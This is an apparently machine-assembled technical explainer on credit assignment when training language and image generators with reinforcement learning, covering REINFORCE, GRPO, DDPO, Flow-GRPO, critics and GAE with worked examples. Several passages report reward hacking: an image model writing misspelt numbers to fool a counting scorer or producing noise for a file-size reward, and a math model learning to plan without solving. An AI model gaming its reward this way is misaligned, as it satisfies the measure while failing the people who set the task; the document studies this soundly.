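# Credit assignment across intermediate steps when training generative models with reinforcement learning

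## Generation as a sequence of decisions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the many actions behind a result deserve credit or blame for it. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and is adjusted to receive more of it. AI laboratories use reinforcement learning to train generative models, which write text, work through mathematics, operate software or make pictures. A generative model builds its output in many small steps, often thousands, and usually receives a single reward when the output is finished. The training method can use that reward to give every step the same score, or it can try to work out a separate score for each. Separate scores should make learning faster and more exact, but a model may learn to raise them without getting better at the task. Much of the research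 on credit assignment examines whether the benefit outweighs this risk.

Marvin Minsky raised the credit assignment problem in 1961. A game of chess ends in a win or loss, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", a line that *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) quotes to define its subject. The simplest solution is to divide the credit equally, giving each of a million decisions one millionth, but Minsky thought this would work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another.

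When a generative model is rewarded only for its finished output, a low reward doesn't show which step caused it. A single step may have ruined an output whose other steps were mostly fine. Penalizing every step equally makes the good steps less likely too. Over many samples, the bad step would stand out because outputs that include it would tend to get lower rewards, but learning this way is slow. Scoring partial outputs along the way is faster, but those scores can mislead, since a partial output that looks good may still lead to a poor final one.

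### Text and images as decision processes

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions (what the program can do in each state), a transition rule (which state follows from a state and an action) and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Here, the generative model is the policy. A trajectory is one complete run.

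Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. In the simplest case, the reward is zero at every step until the model emits its stop token. An answer checker or a trained scoring model then grades the whole text, and this single grade, the end reward, may have to cover many actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical solution at about 500 tokens for school-level arithmetic and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

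To train an image diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real pictures in stages and teach a network to undo it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats this denoising as a decision process. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the slightly cleaner image that the model samples next, and the transition makes that image the current one. The reward is again zero until the picture is finished.

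The step-by-step view lets us compute the probability of what the model did, which reinforcement learning of the kind described below needs. Nobody can compute exactly how probable a diffusion model makes a given finished picture, but the probability of a single denoising step has a short formula. This is because the model draws the next image from a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) whose centre the network computes and whose width is fixed. Black and colleagues compare this with a one-step description, in which the prompt is the state and the whole picture is one action. The one-step description requires an approximate probability. Their algorithm, DDPO, uses the many-step version.

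Many recent image generators use flow matching instead. Training mixes an image with noise in varying proportions and teaches the network the direction from one to the other. Generation follows these directions from noise back to an image. This process is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image, and there are no step probabilities to adjust or alternatives to try. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise at each step and corrects the direction to compensate, which keeps the overall distribution of images at every noise level unchanged. Each step is then a Gaussian draw, and the state, action, transition and reward are the same as for a diffusion model. *AdaGRPO* (2026) starts from the same formulation.

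Agents, meaning models that browse, run code or call other tools, fit the description less well. Zhang treats a whole turn, which is everything the model writes before it gets a response from its environment, as one action. The transition is then partly random, because a web page may load or fail. The state is also partly hidden, because the text log may not record everything in the file system that matters later. Zhang gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-repair setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

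### Value and advantage

The value function V gives the expected final reward if the current policy completes an unfinished output. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model finishes a half-written solution a hundred times and gets it right in sixty, its value is about 0.6. The advantage of a step is how much better it is than the policy's average step from the same point. It is defined as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected final reward after taking action a in state s.

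For text, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Segment Policy Optimization* that the advantage of a step is the value just after it minus the value just before, because appending a token involves no chance and no reward arrives before the end. Suppose a model solves an algebra problem half the time, so that the value of the bare prompt is 0.5. The model chooses a helpful substitution, and the value rises to 0.8. It then drops a minus sign, and the value falls to 0.1, which is above zero because the model sometimes catches such slips. It does not catch this one, and the final answer earns a reward of 0. The three stretches have advantages of +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1, which add up to −0.5, the reward minus the starting value. Exact advantages always add up to this difference because the intermediate values cancel. The helpful substitution receives credit even though the final answer is wrong.

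The value of a state depends on the policy that will complete the output. An elegant opening that the model cannot yet complete has a low value, but the same opening may have a high value after more training, so advantages go out of date. For agents, the change in value over a single turn reflects both the quality of the action and chance events in the environment, so a sensible request can look like a mistake if the server happens to be down.

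### The policy gradient

Most of the methods in this field change the model by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write it in a form that covers many methods at once:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

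Here θ is the model's parameters, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step t. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely in that state. The weight Ψ_t makes the action more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude makes the change stronger. The sum runs over the steps of a trajectory, and 𝔼 is an average over trajectories sampled from the current model, which training estimates from a batch. Ψ_t determines how much credit each action receives, and the methods differ mainly in how they define it.

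The crudest approach is to weight every step by the trajectory's total reward. On average, this updates the model in the right direction. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a toy problem in which only the first of several moves determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. Weighting by total reward also reinforces the later, irrelevant moves in each winning run. But those moves vary from one winning run to the next, so over many runs their reinforcement averages out and contributes only noise. Schulman and colleagues note that the noise gets worse as trajectories get longer, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of all the others.

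Subtracting a baseline from the reward can considerably reduce the scatter in the updates. The baseline must not depend on the action chosen. The average update then stays the same, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one and the baseline's contribution averages to zero. If rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, failures have no effect and each success makes its own steps more likely. With a baseline of 0.5, failures also make their steps less likely. The value of the current state is the natural baseline, and subtracting it from the expected reward after the action gives the advantage. In the toy problem, if the policy picks its first move by a coin flip, the advantage is +0.5 for the good first move and zero for everything after it.

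Schulman and colleagues observe that using the advantage as Ψ_t gives almost the lowest possible variance, which is the scatter of an estimate from sample to sample. The true advantage is unknown, so a training method has to estimate it, commonly with a critic, which is a learned estimate of the value function. This can introduce bias, or systematic error. More samples reduce variance but not bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse because training with biased updates can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

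### What counts as a step

A step is whatever the designer of a training method treats as one action. For text, it can be a token, a sentence, a line of reasoning, a tool call or the entire answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Treating the answer as one action with one weight therefore gives the same policy gradient as treating each token as an action with that same weight. The choice of step matters only when the weights differ, and the important factor is then the number of points at which the method estimates a value.

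Estimating value at more points in an answer locates a mistake more precisely, but each added estimate can be wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that token-level critics are unreliable for language models because each prompt is almost an environment of its own, and training may sample only eight or so answers to it. Giving the whole answer one weight avoids the critic and its bias, but it cannot reward the correct part of a failed solution. As a compromise, they cut the answer into segments and estimate the value at each boundary by having the model complete the answer from there several times. Each sampled completion is called a rollout. The boundaries need not fall at meaningful places. One of their schemes cuts after a set number of tokens to which the model gave low probability, since the value is more likely to change where the model was unsure.

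On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Guo and colleagues report accuracy 6 to 12 percentage points above both a token-level method with a critic and a method with one weight per answer. This is decent evidence for their method as a whole but weaker evidence for its step size, because the method also differs from the one with a critic in how it estimates values. Step size and value estimation can be chosen separately. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) keeps a critic and still gives every token its own advantage, but computes it by comparing the critic's prediction at that token only with its predictions at later segment boundaries, not at every later token.

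In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for treating the whole output as a single step, because only a finished text has a true reward and modelling unfinished ones is unnecessary. When they trained models on human preferences for summaries and chat replies, a basic policy-gradient method that used the full-trajectory reward beat PPO, then the usual critic-based algorithm, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They explain that a pretrained language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each point, which leaves little of the noise that critics are meant to reduce. The argument looks weaker for agents, where, in Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it.

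In image generation, the step size is partly a sampler setting. Liu and colleagues generate their training images in 10 denoising steps and keep the usual 40 for when the trained model is used. Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects in the right number, colours and places, still rose from 63% to 95%. A model can therefore train on decisions four times coarser than the ones it will later make, at least when every step receives the same weight, as in their method.

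### Three meanings of "dense"

A dense signal is any learning signal that differs from step to step within one trajectory. Researchers use the term for three different things, and arguments about whether dense signals are safe often go wrong because they don't distinguish between them.

Some dense signals are refined estimates of the same end reward. A critic or a set of rollouts supplies a separate Ψ_t for each step, but the objective is still to maximise only the end reward. Exact estimates reduce the noise in the update without changing its average, but poor ones may point it the wrong way, and the model can drift towards whatever the critic overrates. Comparing the critic's predictions with the actual end rewards will reveal this measurement error.

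Other methods add neutral rewards, which are rewards at intermediate steps that leave the best policy unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) derived the form these rewards take, called potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ to every state and rewards each step by Φ after the step minus Φ before it. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero for every finished output, all answers to a given prompt receive the same total addition, so the shaping favours none of them. Similarly, a walker who earns a point for every metre towards home and loses one for every metre away gains nothing by going in circles, but would gain if there were no deduction. Schulman and colleagues show that neutral rewards leave the advantage of every action unchanged under any policy, so any help they give must come from making estimation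 easier.

Any other addition to the reward is a goal-changing reward, meaning that its total can differ between two answers to the same prompt and so change which answer is best. Sometimes this is intended. Training on human preferences normally includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model's probabilities from moving away from those of the original model. Ahmadian and colleagues note that without it the text loses coherence. The penalty can differ at every token. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some implementations include it in the reward before computing advantages, and others add it separately to the training objective. Either way, the model is trained to balance a high score against staying close to the original model.

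Sometimes the goal changes by accident. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics with a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, and added up the scores in the usual way. In one training example, the first three steps planned the solution and the next six carried it out, with errors. Training on the summed scores made the planning steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely. The model learned to plan without solving the problem.

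The same scorer can fall into different classes depending on how a method uses it. Suppose it gives 0.8 to every step of a sound solution. If the method sums these scores, a three-step proof gets a reward of 2.4 and a ten-step version of the same proof gets 8, which encourages padding. If the method rewards only the change in score from one step to the next, the seven extra steps add no reward.

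## Training from one reward at the end

The simplest way to train a generative model from an end reward makes no attempt to find out which steps mattered. It gives every step the same credit and relies on averages over many outputs to separate good steps from bad ones. For one prompt, a round of training runs as follows:

1. Sample one or more complete outputs from the current model and record every step.
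2. Give each finished output a single score, the end reward.
3. Subtract a baseline from the score, such as the model's average reward on that prompt.
4. For each step, compute the gradient of its log-probability and multiply it by the score minus the baseline. All steps of one output share the same multiplier.
5. Add up the results over the steps, average them over the outputs, and move the parameters a small distance in that direction.

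*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named algorithms of this kind REINFORCE and showed that their updates follow the gradient of the expected reward. In the policy gradient formula, the weight Ψ_t becomes R − b at every step, where R is the end reward and b is the baseline. The reward can come from any source, because the method needs only the reward's value, not its gradient.

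### The noise in a shared score

A small example shows the drawback of this simplicity. Suppose a model makes 50 choices in a row, picking A or B with equal probability each time. The reward is 1 if the tenth choice is A and 0 if it is B, and the other choices don't affect it. Each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds of picking A, so the gradient of its log-probability is +0.5 when the model picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, every step's gradient is multiplied by +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure.

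For the tenth choice, the gradient and the multiplier always have the same sign. Picking A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and picking B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Either way the update pushes the parameter towards A by 0.25, which is exactly the true gradient. For each of the other 49 choices the two signs are unrelated, so the product is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. These pushes cancel over many samples, but in any one sample all 49 parameters move for no reason. The squared lengths of the two parts of the update are:

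$$\text{signal}^2 = 0.25^2 = 0.0625, \qquad \text{noise}^2 = 49 \times 0.25^2 = 3.0625$$

One sample's squared noise is therefore 49 times its squared signal. Averaging N independent samples leaves the signal at 0.25 and divides the expected squared noise by N, so the ratio falls to 49/N. It takes 49 samples for the noise to equal the signal and 4,900 to shrink the noise to a tenth of the signal's length.

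Without the baseline, failures would produce no update, successes would produce one twice as large, and the ratio for one sample would be 99. Exact advantages would give the tenth choice a weight of ±0.5 and every other choice a weight of zero. This would remove all the noise, so a single sample would give the right direction, and no dense signal could reduce the number of samples needed any further.

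Fair coin flips make the problem look worse than it usually is for a pretrained model. If the model already gave 99% probability to one option at each of the 49 irrelevant choices, the ratio for one sample would drop from 49 to about 1.9. Ahmadian and colleagues rely on this effect when they argue that language models can do without a critic. But the ratio also grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant choices, and a long solution has thousands of tokens.

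### Several updates from one batch

The REINFORCE formula holds only for outputs sampled from the current model. After one update the model has changed and the samples are out of date, which is wasteful when each one took thousands of passes through a large network. Importance sampling lets training reuse them. It multiplies each step's contribution by the ratio of the step's probability under the new model to its probability under the old model that produced it:

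$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take a step, that step counts double. A full correction would also account for the changed probability of reaching that step, by multiplying in the new-to-old probability ratios of all the earlier steps. This product can grow quickly. A ratio of only 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000. Practical methods use only each step's own ratio and accept a small bias, which is tolerable as long as the new model stays close to the old one.

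*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the source of PPO, keeps them close by clipping the ratio. For a step with advantage A, training maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the advantage A is +1. As training makes the step more likely, the objective rises until the ratio reaches 1.2, then stays flat. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the step's probability. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8.

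Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model, but it doesn't identify which steps earned the reward. When an output succeeds, training makes its irrelevant steps more likely, subject to the same limit as the decisive one. If training makes only one update per batch, every probability ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that this leaves the plain policy gradient with a KL penalty.

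### Comparing answers within a group

PPO normally takes its advantages from a critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model in training, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's average as the baseline:

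$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the end reward of answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result goes into PPO's clipped objective as the advantage of every token in that answer, usually along with a KL penalty.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in the two correct solutions gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the six wrong ones gets −0.58. If a correct solution began with a false start that the model later abandoned, the tokens in the false start also get +1.73.

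Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. If only one is correct, that answer gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The division also changes how much each prompt counts, so the average update no longer exactly follows the gradient of the average reward. Some later methods leave the division out. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a prompt it always solves or never solves.

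GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of G answers from each answer's reward. That average includes the answer's own reward, so the baseline depends on the action, which a baseline must not do. The effect is slight, because subtracting the average of all G rewards gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the average of the other G − 1. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the update is therefore a little shorter but points in the same direction.

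*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because comparing those samples is its only source of information about how good an answer is. The comparison gives a good estimate of how hard the prompt is, but it doesn't distinguish between the steps within an answer. In the 50-choice example, the ratio was 49 even with a perfect baseline.

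### DDPO

Black and colleagues used DDPO, which they published in 2023, to train the public text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a single reward at the end of each picture's 50 denoising steps. All 50 steps shared that reward, normalised with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. This is close to GRPO's formula, but it uses the prompt's past rewards instead of rewards from a group.

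The experiments used four rewards. One favored pictures with small JPEG files, and another favored large ones. File size is convenient for an experiment because it is easy to measure but hard to ask for in a prompt. The third reward came from an aesthetics predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings. For the fourth, the prompts described animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. A vision-language model called LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

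DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression (RWR) on all three file-size and aesthetic tasks for the same number of scored pictures. RWR samples pictures, gives the high-scoring ones more weight and trains the model to reproduce them with the ordinary diffusion loss. It treats generation as a single step with an approximate probability. DDPO did slightly better with four clipped updates per batch than with a single REINFORCE update.

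The two methods also differed in how on-policy they were, meaning how closely their training data matched the current model. DDPO collected 256 new pictures per round, while RWR collected 10,000 and made 400 updates on them. To separate the effect of fresher data from that of the objective, Black and colleagues ran RWR with smaller and more frequent batches. This helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR did not match DDPO's final reward at any setting, so fresher data explains at most part of the gap. The test never gave DDPO older data. It also kept the number of updates per round constant, so smaller batches were reused more, which may be why the most frequent schedules did badly. Better credit assignment cannot explain DDPO's lead, because neither method tried to tell one denoising step from another. Describing generation as many steps helped instead by making the probabilities exact.

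In the prompt-matching task, training made the pictures much more faithful to their prompts. The original model never managed some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Black and colleagues think that training on this prompt alone would probably never have improved the results, because there would have been no reward to learn from, and that progress on other prompts carried over. The effects of training also extended to animals outside the training set and to new activities such as taking an exam. Aesthetic training on 45 animals improved pictures of other animals and, to a lesser degree, of household objects.

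DDPO also scored higher than two other methods in smaller comparisons. One was universal guidance, which steers each denoising step using the scorer's gradient. On 50 pictures of a wolf, the aesthetic score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with guidance and 6.63 after DDPO training. The other was DPOK, a policy-gradient method from the same period, which was compared with DDPO on DPOK's four test prompts.

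The model exploited two of the rewards. When the goal was a large file, it first added sharp edges and fine texture, which are hard to compress, and eventually produced pure noise. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the model learned to write the number in the picture. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and the writing led LLaVA to count six. Black and colleagues had no general remedy, so they selected by hand the last version of each model saved before it deteriorated.

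DDPO used no dense signals, so they can't have caused these failures. In both cases the end reward was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, and perfect credit assignment would have led to the noise and the misspelt text sooner.

In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tested the parts of the training method separately. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 to give objects the right colours, shapes and textures, and scored it on prompts not used in training. Each score is an average over three training runs.

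| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 |
| DDPO (clipped updates) | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| Clipped updates, four pictures per prompt | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 |

The method in the last row compares each picture with the average of the other three for the same prompt and does not divide by the standard deviation. With two pictures per prompt, it did about as well as DDPO. The baseline made a clear difference only for texture, which is surprising given how much it should reduce noise. The large improvement in the last row fits the 49/N rule, since the method averages over more samples. Gupta and colleagues claim that K samples per prompt cut the variance by a factor of K², but for independent samples the factor is K. The comparison holds the number of prompts fixed, so the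 method in the last row generated four times as many pictures.

### Making a deterministic sampler random

Flow-GRPO gives a flow-matching model the step probabilities that REINFORCE needs by adding noise at every step and compensating for it. In its scheme, t runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished picture), and v is the network's predicted direction from picture to noise. A step of size Δ is

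$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\left[v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\bigl(x_t + (1-t)\,v\bigr)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,z$$

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its strength. With σ_t = 0 this is the ordinary deterministic step. The compensation is easier to understand once we know what x_t + (1 − t)v stands for. Training mixes a share 1 − t of picture with a share t of noise, and v is the noise minus the picture, so the expression works out to the network's estimate of the noise in the mixture. Each step thus removes slightly more of the estimated noise than usual and puts new noise in its place.

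Liu and colleagues found that the reward rose slowly when they added too little noise, because the pictures in a group were too alike. When they added far too much, the pictures were so degraded that every reward was zero and training failed.

Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 24 pictures per prompt and gave all the denoising steps of a picture the same advantage. Cutting the steps from 40 to 10 during training made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step pictures have visible flaws, but GRPO only requires a comparison of the pictures within a group. The rewards gave partial credit, so a picture with three of the four requested giraffes scored 0.75, and misspelt text lost points for each wrong letter. These scores measure how well the finished picture matches the prompt, but not how much each denoising step contributed.

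The table shows Flow-GRPO's results with and without a KL penalty. The score for the object and text tasks is the share correct, and the score for the third task is the output of PickScore, a model of human preferences. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality that was not used in the reward. The original model's DeQA score was 4.07.

| Task | Score before | Score after, no KL penalty | Score after, with KL penalty | DeQA, no KL penalty | DeQA, with KL penalty |
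|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, counts and positions (GenEval) | 63% | 95% | 95% | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text in pictures | 59% | 93% | 92% | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

On the first two tasks, the model trained without a penalty scored equally well but produced visibly worse pictures. On the preference task, removing the penalty didn't reduce picture quality, but different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented most of these problems but required longer training, and Liu and colleagues still saw the model occasionally exploit the reward on certain prompts. Part of the improvement carried over to harder prompts. After training on pictures of two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

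In *DanceGRPO*, released the same month, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise in the same way and applied the method to video as well as pictures, and to diffusion models as well as flow matching. They too gave every denoising step the same advantage. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they started all samples for a prompt from the same initial noise, because different starting noise led to unstable training and reward exploitation in video. Sharing the noise also makes the comparison within a group fairer, since no sample gets credit for better starting noise. In each round they skipped a random 40% of the denoising steps to save computation.

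On Stable Diffusion v1.4, DanceGRPO raised the score from HPS-v2.1, another model of human preferences, from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297. On the video model HunyuanVideo, DanceGRPO raised the visual quality score by 56% and the motion score by 181%. The training reward came from the same scorer that measured these gains, so the gains may overstate the real improvement, but human artists also preferred the trained models' output.

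Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests, but some of their other results suggest that it might have helped. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone gave pictures an unnatural, "oily" look and lowered the GenEval score of FLUX, a flow-matching model, from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a second reward for matching the prompt raised GenEval to 0.687. Different starting noise also tended to produce similar pictures after training, a loss of variety that Liu and colleagues prevented with the penalty.

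Models trained with added noise are usually run without it. In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the reward of a DDPO-trained model. The reward rose from 0.32 before training to 0.92 with random sampling and 0.84 with deterministic sampling, so most of the gain remained without the noise. Raising the noise level in training by a fifth increased the two scores to 1.03 and 0.92, but raising it by half lowered the deterministic score to 0.77.

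### Where end rewards stand in 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek made GRPO with an end reward prominent for language models. It applied GRPO to its V3 model, released with open weights in December 2024, using prompts from coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering. Xue and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1, the company's later reasoning model, with showing that rewards for the format and the final result are enough to produce long chains of reasoning.

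The recipe was still the usual starting point for research in 2026. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes adding step-level scores, describes standard GRPO as scoring each answer 1 or 0 on its final result and giving every step the same advantage. Papers like this are good evidence of what researchers consider standard, but weaker evidence of how laboratories train their leading open-weight models, which may combine several kinds of reward.

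Image generation has followed the same pattern. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, write that the reward usually comes only at the last step, and name unstable training under such sparse rewards as one of three main obstacles to practical use. Much of the newer work tries to replace the single advantage shared by all steps, on the grounds that early denoising steps fix the layout of a picture and late ones only refine its details.

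An experiment by Xue and colleagues partly supports this. They trained a model on only the first 30% of the denoising steps, where the picture is still mostly noise. Those steps contributed far more than their share of the improvement, but training on all the steps gave a better result.

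## Learning a critic to predict the final reward

A critic can turn a single reward at the end into a separate weight for each step. The idea is much older than generative models. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used a critic to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart. Their program pushed the cart, and its only feedback was a failure signal, which came after a long series of pushes, when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit an end of the track.

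The program had two components. The associative search element chose the pushes and adjusted the rule for choosing them. The adaptive critic element learned to predict failure from the current state of the cart and pole, and it turned changes in this prediction into immediate feedback. A push that brought the system closer to failure was penalized immediately, even if the pole stayed up for a while longer. With this feedback, the program learned to balance the pole. The design is now known as the actor–critic architecture, the name used in *Looking Back on the Actor–Critic Architecture* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 2021). The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function.

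### Temporal-difference learning

The simplest way to train a critic is to wait until each trajectory ends, then move the prediction for every state in it towards the final reward. This is the Monte Carlo method. Its targets are correct on average but noisy, because the final reward depends on everything that happens after that state.

Temporal-difference learning compares each prediction with the next one instead. The difference between them is the temporal-difference error:

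$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r_t is the reward that arrives at step t, and V is the critic's prediction. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, so for the pole, a distant failure is less bad than a near one. Methods for language models usually set γ to 1, as the rest of this section does.

The same error trains both components:

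$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\delta_t, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here η and α are learning rates. The first update moves the critic's prediction towards what happened next. The second takes a policy gradient step with δ_t as the weight Ψ_t.

Suppose failure gives a reward of −1 and the critic starts by predicting 0 everywhere. The pole passes through state B, then state C, and falls. The error at C is −1, so the prediction for C drops. On a later attempt, the pole moves from B to C again. The prediction drops between the two states, so the push made at B gets a negative weight before the pole falls, and the prediction for B drops too. Over many attempts, the lower predictions spread back to earlier states, and the pushes that led to the failure get negative weights.

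Training one prediction on another is called bootstrapping. It avoids the noise of the final outcome, but any error in the prediction for C passes into the prediction for B and into the weight of the update for the step from B to C.

### Generalized advantage estimation

If the critic is exact, δ_t is the true advantage of a token, because it measures the change in value. A real critic is never exact, so a training method has to decide how far to rely on it. Schulman and colleagues introduced generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, to make this adjustable. It adds up the errors from the current step onwards and gives less weight to later ones:

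$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

T is the number of steps and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only the first term remains, and the estimate is the one-step advantage δ_t, which depends entirely on two neighbouring predictions. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V(s_t), the final reward minus the prediction for the current state. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors can add noise but not bias. Values of λ in between mix the two estimates.

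The algebra problem from the first section shows the difference. The value was 0.5 at the start, rose to 0.8 after a helpful substitution, fell to 0.1 after the model dropped a minus sign, and the final reward was 0. Treating each stretch as one step gives these weights:

| Stretch | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful substitution | +0.3 | −0.075 | −0.5 |
| Dropped minus sign | −0.7 | −0.75 | −0.8 |
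| Rest of the solution | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With λ = 1, the helpful substitution is penalized for the later slip, which adds noise but no bias. The model solves the problem 80% of the time after that substitution, so the average weight over many samples is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, the same as with λ = 0.

### The 50-choice example with a critic

In the 50-choice example, only the tenth choice affects the reward. With the average reward as the baseline, the squared noise for one sample was 49 times the squared signal. An exact critic would predict 0.5 until the model makes the tenth choice, then 1 or 0 for the rest of the run.

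Subtracting this value from the end reward (λ = 1) gives choices 11 to 50 a weight of zero, since the outcome is already settled when the model makes them. Choices 1 to 9 still get +0.5 or −0.5 at random, because the value before each one does not depend on how the tenth turns out. The ratio falls from 49 to 9. With λ = 0, the weights are the exact advantages, so the ratio is 0. With λ = 0.9, it is about 3.6.

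λ = 0 is the obvious setting when the critic is exact, but even a small critic error can bias the gradient. Suppose the critic's prediction is 0.1 too high whenever the model has just picked A at choice 30, and correct everywhere else. Choice 30 is irrelevant, so its true gradient is zero. The one-step advantage is +0.1 after A and 0 after B. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A, so picking A pushes the parameter towards A by 0.05, and picking B doesn't move it. The average push is 0.025 per sample, which is a tenth of the true signal at choice 10, and using more samples doesn't reduce it.

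The prediction returns to its correct level at choice 31, which therefore gets a weight of −0.1. This doesn't cancel the effect of the bonus at choice 30. The −0.1 applies whichever option the model picks at choice 31, so its effect there averages out to zero, but the bonus depends on which option the model picks at choice 30, so its effect remains. GAE with a higher λ passes part of the −0.1 back to choice 30, which shrinks the false push to 0.025 × (1 − λ), or zero at λ = 1.

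The better setting depends on the number of samples. With this faulty critic, the one-step advantage (λ = 0) gives an update closer to the true gradient than λ = 1 does for up to about 900 samples. Beyond that, the noise at λ = 1 has averaged out, while the bias at λ = 0 remains. The one-step advantage is also closer than the plain average-reward baseline, which needs no critic, for up to about 4,900 samples.

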